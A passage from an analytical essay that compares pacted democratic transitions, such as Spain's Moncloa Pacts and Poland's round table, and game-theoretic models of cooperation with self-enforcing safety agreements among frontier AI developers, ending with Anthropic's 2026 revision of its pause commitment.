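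Both sides kept enough of their promises for the deal to last. The government introduced a wealth tax and made tax fraud a crime within weeks. Inflation fell to about 16 per cent by the end of 1978, though unemployment kept rising. The pacts did all three things on O'Donnell and Schmitter's list: they left private property alone, spread the gains and losses, and kept the negotiation among party leaders. They also allowed time to finish the constitution, because a wave of strikes during the drafting might have given the army an excuse to intervene. When officers did storm parliament in February 1981, the coup collapsed within a day, and the Socialists took office peacefully the following year.

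But Spain already had courts, a civil service, a tax administration and a single army before anybody bargained. Fast growth in the 1960s had given it an industrial economy and a large middle class, so it fits Lipset's theory as well as Rustow's. Memories of the civil war also made people afraid of more fighting. National unity was weaker. Schmitter says that he and O'Donnell took settled borders for granted in the countries they studied, with Spain as a partial exception. The main Basque nationalist party abstained on the constitution, and ETA went on killing for decades.

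Spain therefore shows that enemies can negotiate new rules without trusting each other. But Spain had a functioning state, so it is not evidence that they could have done so without one. The later successes are not independent evidence, since politicians elsewhere deliberately copied Spain, as both Schmitter and McFaul observe.

### Who would play these parts in AI

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their work to it is an analogy. The frontier developers are the nearest thing to a regime, because they control what everyone else wants a say in. Amodei looks like a soft-liner because he helped to build the present arrangement and still benefits from it, but says it cannot safely continue without outside checks. The hard-liners would be executives who want full speed and no outside limits. The moderates would include officials, researchers and advocacy groups that would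 accept continued development with independent inspection. The radicals would be campaigners who want frontier development to stop.

The American government does not fit any of these roles well. It can act like a very strong opposition, as when it dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, but it also wants the AI they are building.

There is probably no stalemate either. The government and the companies depend on each other, since officials cannot build frontier models and the companies cannot escape American law. But the government could legislate and chooses not to, which makes it a stronger party holding back rather than one that has tried to win and failed.

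The companies would reach a stalemate only if each had given up hope of winning. In the calculation above, a side settles only if it thinks its chances of winning are below a certain level, and the larger the prize, the more a compromise must offer. A developer spending tens of billions of dollars on the next generation of models presumably thinks its chances are decent. The rivalry is also young. The first of the main AI agreements dates only from 2023, whereas Swedish suffrage campaigners had organised nationally for 17 years before the 1907 compromise.

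Przeworski's argument is more encouraging. No developer can be sure of leading in two years, so each has some reason to want rules that would protect it if it fell behind. Yet the Accord contains no such protection. The companies may be less uncertain than they should be, or the talks may not have reached that subject.

### Can the parties divide and reverse the stakes?

Some AI issues are as easy to compromise on as the size of a wage rise, but others are about as hard as the choice of an official language, or harder.

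| Matter | Can the parties split it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government review before a release | Yes, by the day | Yes |
| What an external auditor may see | Yes, by type of access | Mostly, though a leaked secret stays leaked |
| Speed of development | In principle, if they can measure it | A company may never recover lost ground |
| Release of an open-weight model | Partly, for instance by holding back the most capable models | No, because copies stay in circulation |
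| A decisive lead through recursive self-improvement | Not if only one company can have it | Probably not |

The 2026 agreements stay near the top of this table. Rivals can settle matters like the August review scheme and the Accord's auditors, and the companies left the pace of development for later, as the theory of pacts would predict.

But limiting the agenda has a different effect in AI. The Moncloa Pacts left private property alone and still helped deliver the democratic constitution that most of the opposition wanted. If the greatest danger in AI comes from the speed of the race, an agreement that leaves speed alone misses much of its purpose. The companies may address speed once they have learned to work together on easier issues, as in Rustow's account of habituation, but they would have to do so before anyone gains an irreversible lead.

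### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that developers compete with one another and do not govern. Suárez made concessions to people whose cooperation he needed, and the hard-liners in his own camp could not use those concessions to take his voters. When a cautious developer slows down, much of the benefit goes to its rivals, which may have promised nothing. The two sides in Spain were also bargaining over one state, so both had to live under the constitution once it was in force. The loser of an election there could try again, while a company that loses the race may go out of business before another round.

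Rustow, the leading opponent of preconditions, still insisted on one background condition, and AI may lack that too. He thought people could not make decisions together until it was clear who belonged. In AI that isn't clear, because the frontier group has a vague boundary, Chinese developers are outside it, and newcomers can join the race at any time. His argument supports the first premise, that rivals can agree because each prefers a compromise, only when a group's membership is settled and its members have fought to a standstill, which are both prior conditions.

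AI companies face an easier task in one way than Spanish politicians did. A transition pact has to work before anyone accepts a common authority, whereas American developers are already subject to courts and a legislature that could turn their promises into law. This makes an agreement among developers more likely to last, but also a weaker test of whether bargaining can work without institutions.

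Habituation may fail even if AI developers sign an agreement. It worked in Sweden partly because elections rewarded politicians who believed in the new rules. AI companies answer to customers and investors, who may instead reward whichever developer releases the best model first. Amodei's "race to the top" would be the commercial counterpart of Rustow's mechanism, though it works best for the leading developer.

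## The case against relying on leaders' choices

Rustow, then O'Donnell and Schmitter, shifted attention from a society's conditions to its leaders' decisions. Their critics mostly accept that leaders matter, but object that leaders choose from options they inherited, that the theory relies too heavily on successful cases, that one side may be strong enough to dictate the result, and that self-interest alone does not explain why enemies compromise.

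### Leaders inherit their options

The political scientist Terry Karl introduced the term "structured contingency" in 1990 for the view that leaders make choices, but existing structures limit their options. In *Getting to Democracy* (1991), she argued that nearly every supposed precondition for democracy had a counterexample. Several countries had become democratic during severe economic crises, while incomes were falling. Brazil and Argentina had become democratic with the same Catholic and hierarchical culture that scholars had once used to explain their dictatorships. Karl suggested that wealth, trust and tolerance might result from long-running democracy rather than cause it.

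But she also held that some deals are impossible whatever the leaders want, because some groups start with more money or support than others and all of them negotiate inside institutions left over from the old regime. In Latin America the main limit was the army, which might not tolerate a government that cut its privileges. In Eastern Europe it was ruling-party officials, who held the administrative posts and controlled most of the economy. Suárez had an advantage in Spain. Some officers were dangerous, but Franco had already put the army as an institution under civilian control.

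Early bargains also limit later ones. Venezuela's parties agreed on a common economic programme before their election, so voters had no say in it. Karl warned that the guarantees used to persuade generals and property owners to accept democracy can later prevent reform, a danger she called "freezing". In *Rethinking Agency and Structure in the Study of Regime Change* (1999), James Mahoney and Richard Snyder compared ways of combining explanations based on leaders' choices with those based on social and economic conditions. One works like a funnel, narrowing from broad conditions to leaders' decisions. In another, called path-dependent, a decision at a critical moment creates institutions that restrict everyone afterwards.

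Defenders of contingent choice can reply that structural conditions explain too little by themselves. McFaul points out that Russia and Belarus shared much of their history and culture but ended up with different regimes. Poland had the same religion and nearly the same location a century earlier but did not become a democracy then, because someone also had to act at the right moment. This is a good argument that leaders matter, but it does not show that they can succeed without favourable conditions. Karl herself still accepted one of the older claims about obstacles to democracy, that a lasting democracy is very hard to build where landowners who depend on repressed labour dominate the economy.

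### Too many successes

The early theorists drew mainly on Southern Europe and Latin America, and McFaul says they deliberately left out failed transitions. He mentions Angola, where rival forces had been deadlocked for decades without negotiating a transition to democracy. The omission matters because finding a stalemate behind each of ten successful transitions would be much weaker evidence that stalemate causes success if thirty countries that failed had also had one.

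Thomas Carothers, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a broader attack in *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002). He looked at nearly 100 countries that Western governments and aid agencies described as in transition to democracy, and judged that probably fewer than 20 were clearly on their way to a well-functioning democracy or still making progress. A few had gone back to dictatorship. Most were in what he called a grey zone, where he saw two common patterns. In one, rival parties alternate in power but are corrupt, ineffective and cut off from the public. In the other, a single party or leader controls the state so thoroughly that the opposition has little prospect of winning.

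He blamed several assumptions, including that a country's wealth, history and institutions would have little effect on the outcome. He wrote that by the 1990s optimists believed "anyone can do it". But the more successful countries tended to be relatively wealthy and to have some past experience of political pluralism. He also criticised the assumption that new democracies would start with a working state. About 20 countries in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had to build national institutions from nothing, and their new leaders often cared more about securing power and resources for themselves than about building those institutions.

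O'Donnell and Schmitter can fairly answer some of these criticisms. Carothers was writing mainly about officials and aid workers, who he says based their model mostly on their own reading of events and only partly on academic work. He also argues that wealth affects a country's odds of becoming democratic, not that poor countries cannot do so. His count of a hundred countries doesn't measure how often pacts fail, because many of those countries never had a serious negotiation between government and opposition. It includes places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, which aid agencies called transitional on very weak evidence. Measuring the failure rate would require a list of attempted pacts.

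### The stronger side may decide

If stalemate produces democracy, countries with evenly matched sides should do best. McFaul checked this against 28 post-communist states and found almost the opposite.

He measured the balance of power by the elections that decided each country's legislature between about 1989 and 1992. If either the old communist party or its challengers won more than 60 per cent, he classed that side as stronger, and otherwise he classed the balance as even. He then checked Freedom House's ratings of each country about ten years later. Nine of the twelve countries where the challengers were stronger had become democracies, but only two of the nine with an even balance had. Where the old rulers were clearly stronger, they mostly set up new dictatorships. In his view, the stronger side wrote the rules, so the result depended on whether that side believed in democracy.

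Conflict often broke out when power was evenly balanced, because each side could persuade itself that it would win. In Russia, stalemates in 1991 and 1993 both ended in the use of force. In Tajikistan, the old ruling clan tried to restore its control instead of sharing power, and the civil war that followed killed about 50,000 people within a year.

McFaul concludes that democrats with power, rather than a compromise with the Communists, created Polish democracy. The round-table talks of 1989 produced what looks like a classic pact. The Communists kept 35 per cent of the seats in the main chamber of parliament for themselves and 30 per cent for their allies, and opened the rest to competition. Solidarity, an opposition movement that had begun as a trade union, then swept the contested seats. Once both sides knew how weak the Communists were, the concessions quickly unravelled.

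That seems a little unfair to the round table. The talks produced the election that revealed Solidarity's strength, and without them the Communists might have gone on overestimating their own. McFaul's measure also favours his thesis somewhat, because a country where the opposition can win over 60 per cent in a contested election is already partly democratic. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt objected that the balance of power itself needs explaining.

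In McFaul's own exceptions, other conditions also mattered. Armenia, Georgia and Bosnia had strong challengers but also violent disputes over territory, which helped nationalists with little interest in democracy. Bulgaria and Romania did better than their starting positions suggested, and he attributes this to their hopes of joining the European Union and NATO. His evidence still allows a role for compromise, but it counts heavily against the idea that an even balance of power is enough.

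### What rivals think a conflict means

Another criticism is that the theory oversimplifies motives. In *Rethinking democratic transition*, Edles (1995) criticised what she called the "pact school", in which she included Przeworski, O'Donnell and Schmitter, and Higley and Burton. She asked why negotiated transitions are so rare if compromise is so plainly in everybody's interest. She thought these scholars explained success by calculation, then turned to fear, character or lessons from history whenever that explanation failed.

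Spain was her main example. People can use memories of a civil war to demand revenge as easily as they can learn from them the moderation that scholars often attribute to Spanish politicians. Edles argued that Spaniards had gradually come to see the war as a shared tragedy, which made confrontation shameful and reconciliation admirable. The exiled Communist leadership adopted a policy of "national reconciliation" in 1956. In 1971 an assembly of the Catholic Church, which had been close to Franco, asked pardon for having failed to reconcile a divided nation. By the time party leaders began negotiating, much of the public already expected them to compromise.

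Violence against the state meant something different in the Basque Country, where under Franco many people had come to see it as the only way to express Basque identity in public. Fewer than half of Basque voters took part in the 1978 constitutional referendum, compared with 68 per cent across Spain. Basques had also suffered terribly in the civil war, so experience of war alone cannot explain the difference.

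Supporters of the pact school could answer that interests explain the Basque case. Nationalists wanted a degree of self-rule that Madrid would not grant, and independence is hard to divide. Edles also offered her critique as a theoretical refutation, not an empirical one, and it is open to the charge of circularity that she makes against others, because a spirit of reconciliation is easy to find in a country that has already reconciled. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure these shared meanings before the talks and see whether they predicted the outcome.

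Rivals may first need a similar understanding of what they are trying to avoid, but her argument doesn't imply that they must also share democratic values.

### Forty-five attempts

The best available list of attempts is in *Preconditions for pacted transitions* (Iakovlev, 2023, *European Political Science Review*), which covers 45 cases since 1974 in which a government in crisis opened talks with its opponents and at least one round took place. Twenty-nine led to democracy, seven produced an agreement but not democracy, and nine collapsed. A country counted as having democratised if its score on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy had risen by at least 0.15 three years after the pact.

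Iakovlev asked whether the outcome depended on four things: a trade union at the talks, the Catholic Church at the talks, an established opposition party, and an old regime run by a party or the army instead of one dominant individual. He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method designed for a few dozen cases in which different combinations of causes may lead to the same result. It works roughly as follows:

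1. The researcher gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for every condition and for the outcome. An opposition party less than two years old, for example, scores 0 as an established party, while one about ten years old scores 1.
2. The researcher sorts the cases by their combination of conditions. Four conditions make 16 possible combinations, of which 14 actually occurred.
3. Combinations that lead to the outcome reliably enough count as sufficient for it. Iakovlev required a score of at least 0.75.
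4. The researcher removes any condition that makes no difference and is left with the simplest description of the successful combinations.

Two measures show how good the description is. Write *x* for how fully a case meets the description and *y* for how fully it shows the outcome, and add up over all cases:

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

coverage = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y*

Consistency is high if cases that meet the description nearly always have the outcome, and coverage is high if the description accounts for most of the outcome. Suppose three countries score 1, 1 and 0 on the description and 1, 0.5 and 1 on the outcome, democracy (the scores are invented). Taking the lower of each country's two scores gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. Consistency is 1.5 divided by the total of the description scores, 2, which is 0.75. Coverage is 1.5 divided by the total of the democracy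 scores, 2.5, which is 0.6.

Iakovlev found two routes to democracy. One was a trade union at the talks. The other was a party or military regime facing either an established opposition party or the Catholic Church. Together they had a consistency of 0.92 and a coverage of 0.69, leaving nearly a third of the democratic outcome unexplained. Coverage can count cases in part. When each case is counted as a whole, 21 of the 29 successes fit at least one route. In his summary, Iakovlev also lists the Comoros among the explained cases, but he coded the country as meeting none of the four conditions.

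His text gives the number of talks with a trade union as 16, while his table of cases contains 17. Going by the table, democracy followed in 16 of the 17 attempts with a union, the exception being Sudan in 1985. It followed in 13 of the 28 without one. The routes overlap a great deal, so it helps to separate them:

| Conditions present | Attempts | Democracy followed | Agreement only | Collapse |
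|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade union only | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Party or military regime with an established opposition party or the Church, but no union | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither route | 22 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Iakovlev argues that a union helps because it can make credible threats and credible commitments. It can call a strike if the government breaks its word, and a strike damages the economy in a way that a street protest usually does not. A disciplined union can also make its members keep a deal. Unions tend to survive the fall of the regime, so they can still punish a broken promise a year or two later, when new parties may have split or disappeared.

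This fits poorly with O'Donnell and Schmitter's view that successful pacts keep mass movements out of the negotiations. McFaul quotes Karl's 1990 remark that no stable democracy had come from a transition in which mass actors gained control, even briefly. A union can negotiate without taking control, so Karl's remark is compatible with Iakovlev's findings, but his cases give little support for excluding organised labour. In his coding, Spain succeeded without a union in the negotiations, though it had long-established opposition parties.

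The evidence has serious limits. Only six attempts had a union without the other route, which is a small number to support a claim about unions in particular. Governments also didn't invite unions at random. The unions that took part had survived a dictatorship and were too important to ignore, which suggests their societies were already well organised. Iakovlev checked that countries with unions at the talks weren't significantly richer, but he had no data to rule out a deeper social cause.

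Three years is also a short test. Tunisia counts as a success, although its president suspended parliament in 2021. Taiwan counts as an agreement without democracy, although Carothers listed it among the leading successes of the period. Scholars also disagree about what was a pact. Iakovlev counts Czechoslovakia as one, but McFaul sees only a government that gave way to a stronger opposition.

### Schmitter's second thoughts

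Schmitter later revised some of his conclusions. In *Twenty-Five Years, Fifteen Findings* (2010), he wrote that democratisation had been easier than he expected. He argued that the new democracies were easier to establish because they changed less than earlier ones had, especially in redistributing property and power. Old elites put up little resistance once they discovered how much they could keep.

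If he is right, the number of successful pacts is weaker evidence for the power of negotiation than it seems. Leaders readily agree to changes that require them to give up little, and some of the successful pacts may have involved only such changes.

### What is left of the first premise

The first premise survives fairly well as far as it says that rivals can agree with no conditions in place. Nine of Iakovlev's attempts had none of his four conditions, and six of those still produced an agreement. Three of the six led to democracy. So none of the four is a prior condition in the strict sense. For a trade union, with D standing for democracy three years later:

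P(D | union) = 16/17 ≈ 0.94

P(D | no union) = 13/28 ≈ 0.46

Leaders can therefore sign without an organised counterweight, meaning a body that exists before the deal and can impose serious consequences for breaking it. They sometimes succeed without one, but success has been much more common where the opposition had such a body behind it. The premise's claim about preferring compromise remains untested, because the list includes only leaders who were already willing to talk and omits rivals who never negotiated.

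Iakovlev's percentages come from talks about ending dictatorships and do not transfer to AI. Accepting an auditor is a much smaller step for a company than giving up power is for a dictator. American developers also operate under a working state, which Carothers found missing in many failed transitions. But American and Chinese developers would have no common state to enforce an agreement between them.

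The idea of a counterweight applies better to the Accord, because there too somebody has to be able to respond when a powerful party breaks its word. It is not obvious who could. Advocacy groups and research institutes can embarrass a company, but they cannot stop a training run. Employees of AI companies could in principle refuse to work, a possibility that *Who is at the table and who is left out* examines. The federal government has more than enough power, but it also wants the technology. If McFaul is right that the stronger side's beliefs decide the outcome, the administration's own view of safety will matter more than the text it persuaded six companies to sign.

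Edles's argument suggests another weakness, which is that leaders can interpret the same events differently. Amodei took the incidents of summer 2026 as a reason to slow down, while Trump resisted new rules. The companies and the government share an interest in avoiding similar incidents, but they have not agreed on what caused the ones that summer.

The Polish case may be the most useful warning for frontier developers. The Communists and Solidarity made their deal when neither knew how strong the other was, and it collapsed within months of an election that showed their relative strength. Among AI companies, each major model release can change what rivals believe about their relative strength. Developers may accept a common limit while they think they are about equal, but one that discovers it is well ahead has a new reason to leave the agreement.

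## When an agreement enforces itself

Nobody can compel a signatory to keep to the Accord, so to last it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps to it out of its own interest. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives fairly exact conditions for this.

### A single decision

Suppose two frontier developers agree to spend three months testing every new model. Each then decides whether to comply or race. The table gives Developer A's payoff in invented units, which cover everything it cares about, from profit to avoiding a disaster. Developer B faces the same numbers.

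| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing the agreement doesn't help, even though both developers may sincerely wish they could both comply, because a signature doesn't change these payoffs.

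### Repeated decisions

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Let *d* be the weight a developer puts on the next period. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff today. A developer's *d* can be low because it is impatient or because it doubts that there will be a next period.

Suppose that each developer complies until the other races, and then races for ever. This strategy is called a grim trigger. Complying for ever is worth

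3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

A developer that races now gets 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Compliance is at least as good if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two developers can therefore keep an agreement without a court, an inspector or goodwill if each gives the next period at least half the weight of the present one. The threat of retaliation deters cheating as a fine would. A developer that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later period. If *d* is the weight of the next period relative to the present one, those losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which equals the gain of 2 at *d* = 0.5 and rises to 18 at *d* = 0.9.

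Retaliation does not have to last forever. This matters in AI because a developer that punishes a rival by racing adds to a danger they both face. With *d* at 0.9, one period of retaliation lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.8, slightly less than it gained by cheating. Two periods lower it by 3.42, enough to outweigh the gain. The developers could then go back to complying.

But racing forever is also stable, because if each developer expects the other to race, neither gains by complying alone. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bargaining can help because developers that talk can agree on which of the two patterns to expect.

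### Hidden breaches and decisive leads

The calculation assumes that a breach comes to light after one period. Training happens inside a company's own data centres, so a rival may take longer to notice. Let *k* be the number of periods in which the cheat collects 5 before retaliation begins, and assume that the other developer can't guess the truth from its own falling sales. Compliance then requires

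3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k*, which simplifies to *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5

For *k* = 2, *d* must be at least 0.71, and for *k* = 3 at least 0.79.

The relationship may also end. Suppose one side has a 20 per cent chance in every period of gaining a decisive lead and no longer needing the agreement. The next period now counts only if the agreement lasts until then, so a *d* of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

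| Periods before detection | *d* needed | With *d* = 0.9 | With *d* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | 0.71 | Holds | Barely holds |
| 3 | 0.79 | Holds | Fails |

The two problems together break the agreement, though neither would alone. Two patient developers can sustain it despite three periods of concealment if neither is about to gain a decisive lead, and despite the risk of a decisive lead if breaches are detected quickly. The example also makes the agreement look slightly more stable than it would be, because it gives both developers the same prospects after a decisive lead, whoever cheated. In practice, the developer that raced in secret is more likely to get ahead.

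### What a penalty has to cost

Now suppose that a developer caught racing pays a penalty *F*, and that the probability of catching it is *q*. Racing against a compliant rival is worth 5 − *qF*, so compliance pays better when

*qF* > 2

Against a rival that races, *qF* needs to exceed only 1. A *qF* above 2 therefore makes compliance the better choice whatever the other side does, even if the two developers never meet again. If inspectors catch one breach in four, *F* has to be more than 8.

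The formula also shows that inspection alone achieves nothing, because if *F* is zero then *qF* is zero however good the inspectors are. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a voluntary agreement, rivals may supply the penalty themselves by going back to racing, if they learn of the breach in time. Under the Accord, however, the auditor reports to the company's own board and not to its competitors.

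### When trust is enough

This changes if racing alone is less attractive. Suppose an untested model is so dangerous, to its own developer as well as everyone else, that the payoff from racing while the other developer complies falls from 5 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each developer then does better by complying if the other complies (3 rather than 2) and by racing if the other races (1 rather than 0). This is a coordination game, in which the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the other side will comply.

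Let *p* be the probability that the other developer complies. Complying is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Compliance is therefore best when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 0.5

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Trust corresponds to *p*, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. A change in any payoff alters how much trust a developer needs to cooperate.

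| Factor | What it means here | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both comply | 3 becomes 4 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays less | 2 becomes 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both race | 1 becomes 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Low exposure | Complying alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 0.33 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that trust and incentives can substitute for each other. Askell and her co-authors therefore recommended correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks or that their interests conflict more than they really do. They also warned against focusing on relative gains when absolute gains matter more. That advice is useful if developers have misread their situation, but a developer that really does gain 5 by racing alone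 would still have a reason to race after getting better information.

Larger groups need more trust. Five of the Accord's signatories are frontier developers, so each depends on four others. If one defector is enough to spoil the agreement and each company decides independently, each of those four must be about 84 per cent likely to comply to give an even chance that they all do. Adding Chinese developers would raise the requirement further.

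### Which game are developers playing?

One answer is that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. The best-known formal model for this view is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which represents how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

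Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each knows the other's capability, and losing is as bad for them as a disaster. If both choose full safety, the stronger team wins with a score of −0.4 against −0.6. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting safety below 0.8, so the stronger team cuts its safety too. This continues until the weaker team has no safety left to cut and scores 0.4. The stronger team can match that score only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, so it wins with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap in capability were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would be 95 per cent.

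Close rivals are therefore the most dangerous in this model, whereas O'Donnell and Schmitter expected evenly matched sides to settle. The results differ partly because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a breach. The weaker team has less reason to cut safety so far if it would still get something valuable after losing. This is the argument for a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extremely large profits.

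*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner's advantage is so great that players deploy early rather than wait, however large the potential catastrophe. This could happen because, if a rival will release a dangerous system anyway, the catastrophe is about equally likely whether a company races or waits, so its size makes little difference to the choice.

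In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that advance a technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. Continuing raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the gains, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firms face a coordination game, in which each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

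They quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. The question helps distinguish the two games, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it were certain that its rivals would pause. But Hassabis's answer didn't commit him to pausing, and a chief executive who privately planned to race would probably have said the same thing.

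In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop racing by a definite point if they see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational. Each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. Firms may also suspect that a rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust they race to ruin, with moderate trust they may either stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust two rational firms rarely race for ever. Fudenberg and Koh also found that, at moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make cooperation harder, because each firm can wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and that cooperation returns only when detection is faster still.

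### How dangerous does racing have to be?

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), defines the boundary between the games more exactly. In its model, each firm can vary its speed and resume after a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a share of the maximum development speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

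In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then decide what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

If λ is below the lower cutoff, either firm gains by abandoning a joint slowdown, so the slowdown can't last. Between the cutoffs, restraint and racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above the upper cutoff, restraint is stable but permanent racing isn't, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

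With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint stable at lower levels of danger because a firm that holds itself to the pace of safety research gives up less growth. In an example from the middle region, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing throughout. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race if it expects its rival to race too.

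The two papers also differ from *Strategic Preemption* on this point. In both papers, the leading firm's capability determines the risk, so a leader that holds back makes itself safer, at least until its rival catches up. If several companies are about equally close to a dangerous system, none of them can make itself safer by holding back alone.

Secrecy matters here as it did in the simple game. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide new capability for a fixed time before deploying it, as AI companies do with internal models. In the middle region, restraint survives only if that lag is short enough. With the values above, *g* at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable lag under their formula is about 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. (The units don't correspond to months.) Restraint therefore requires much faster detection when firms see less danger in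 racing. Above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any lag because the prospect of disaster is enough to deter firms from racing.

Which game the developers are playing thus depends on how likely they think a disaster is, and they may disagree. Suppose one developer gets 2 from racing alone and the other, which thinks the danger is exaggerated, gets 5. The sceptic races whatever the other does. The cautious developer knows this and races too, because it then gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. One sceptic is therefore enough to turn a coordination game into a race, even if all the other developers are sincere.

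Governments have the same disagreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every area, fails even if we grant several of its supporters' assumptions, including that another country is already racing or soon will be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both papers make it more plausible that states are in a coordination game, but each government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and Trump answered Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

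### Commitments that carry a sanction

Another group of models does not assume that companies calculate so carefully. In evolutionary game theory, companies copy whatever has worked well for others, and the models show which behaviour spreads. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of *W* development steps. A safe developer pays an extra cost in each round and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1, but takes on a risk. If *W* is 12 and *s* is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes in 8 rounds and the safe one in 12.

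*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) starts from a race of this kind and compares two ways of punishing companies. The first is to punish every company that takes risks, which can leave society worse off. The second is to let each company choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and to punish only those that join and then break it. The second produced good outcomes in every version of a short race that the researchers considered, whether an institution or the other companies imposed the punishment.

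This is encouraging for the second premise, because it suggests that no enforcement body has to exist beforehand. But someone has to impose the punishment, and the Accord provides for no sanctions. The 2019 model also assumes that the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself. If a disaster would hurt everyone, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a company can't escape it just by being careful, and companies that copied successful rivals would grow more reckless until the disaster came.

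### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In both simple games, a promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do is hard to keep. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also gives rivals no reason to hold back, because they benefit from the promise whether or not they do. Anthropic made roughly this kind of promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy specified the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

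Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
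- **Governments had moved slowly.** Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- **One company could not meet the highest requirements.** The research organisation RAND had described the top standard of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a company executive, speaking to TIME, questioned the sense of making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

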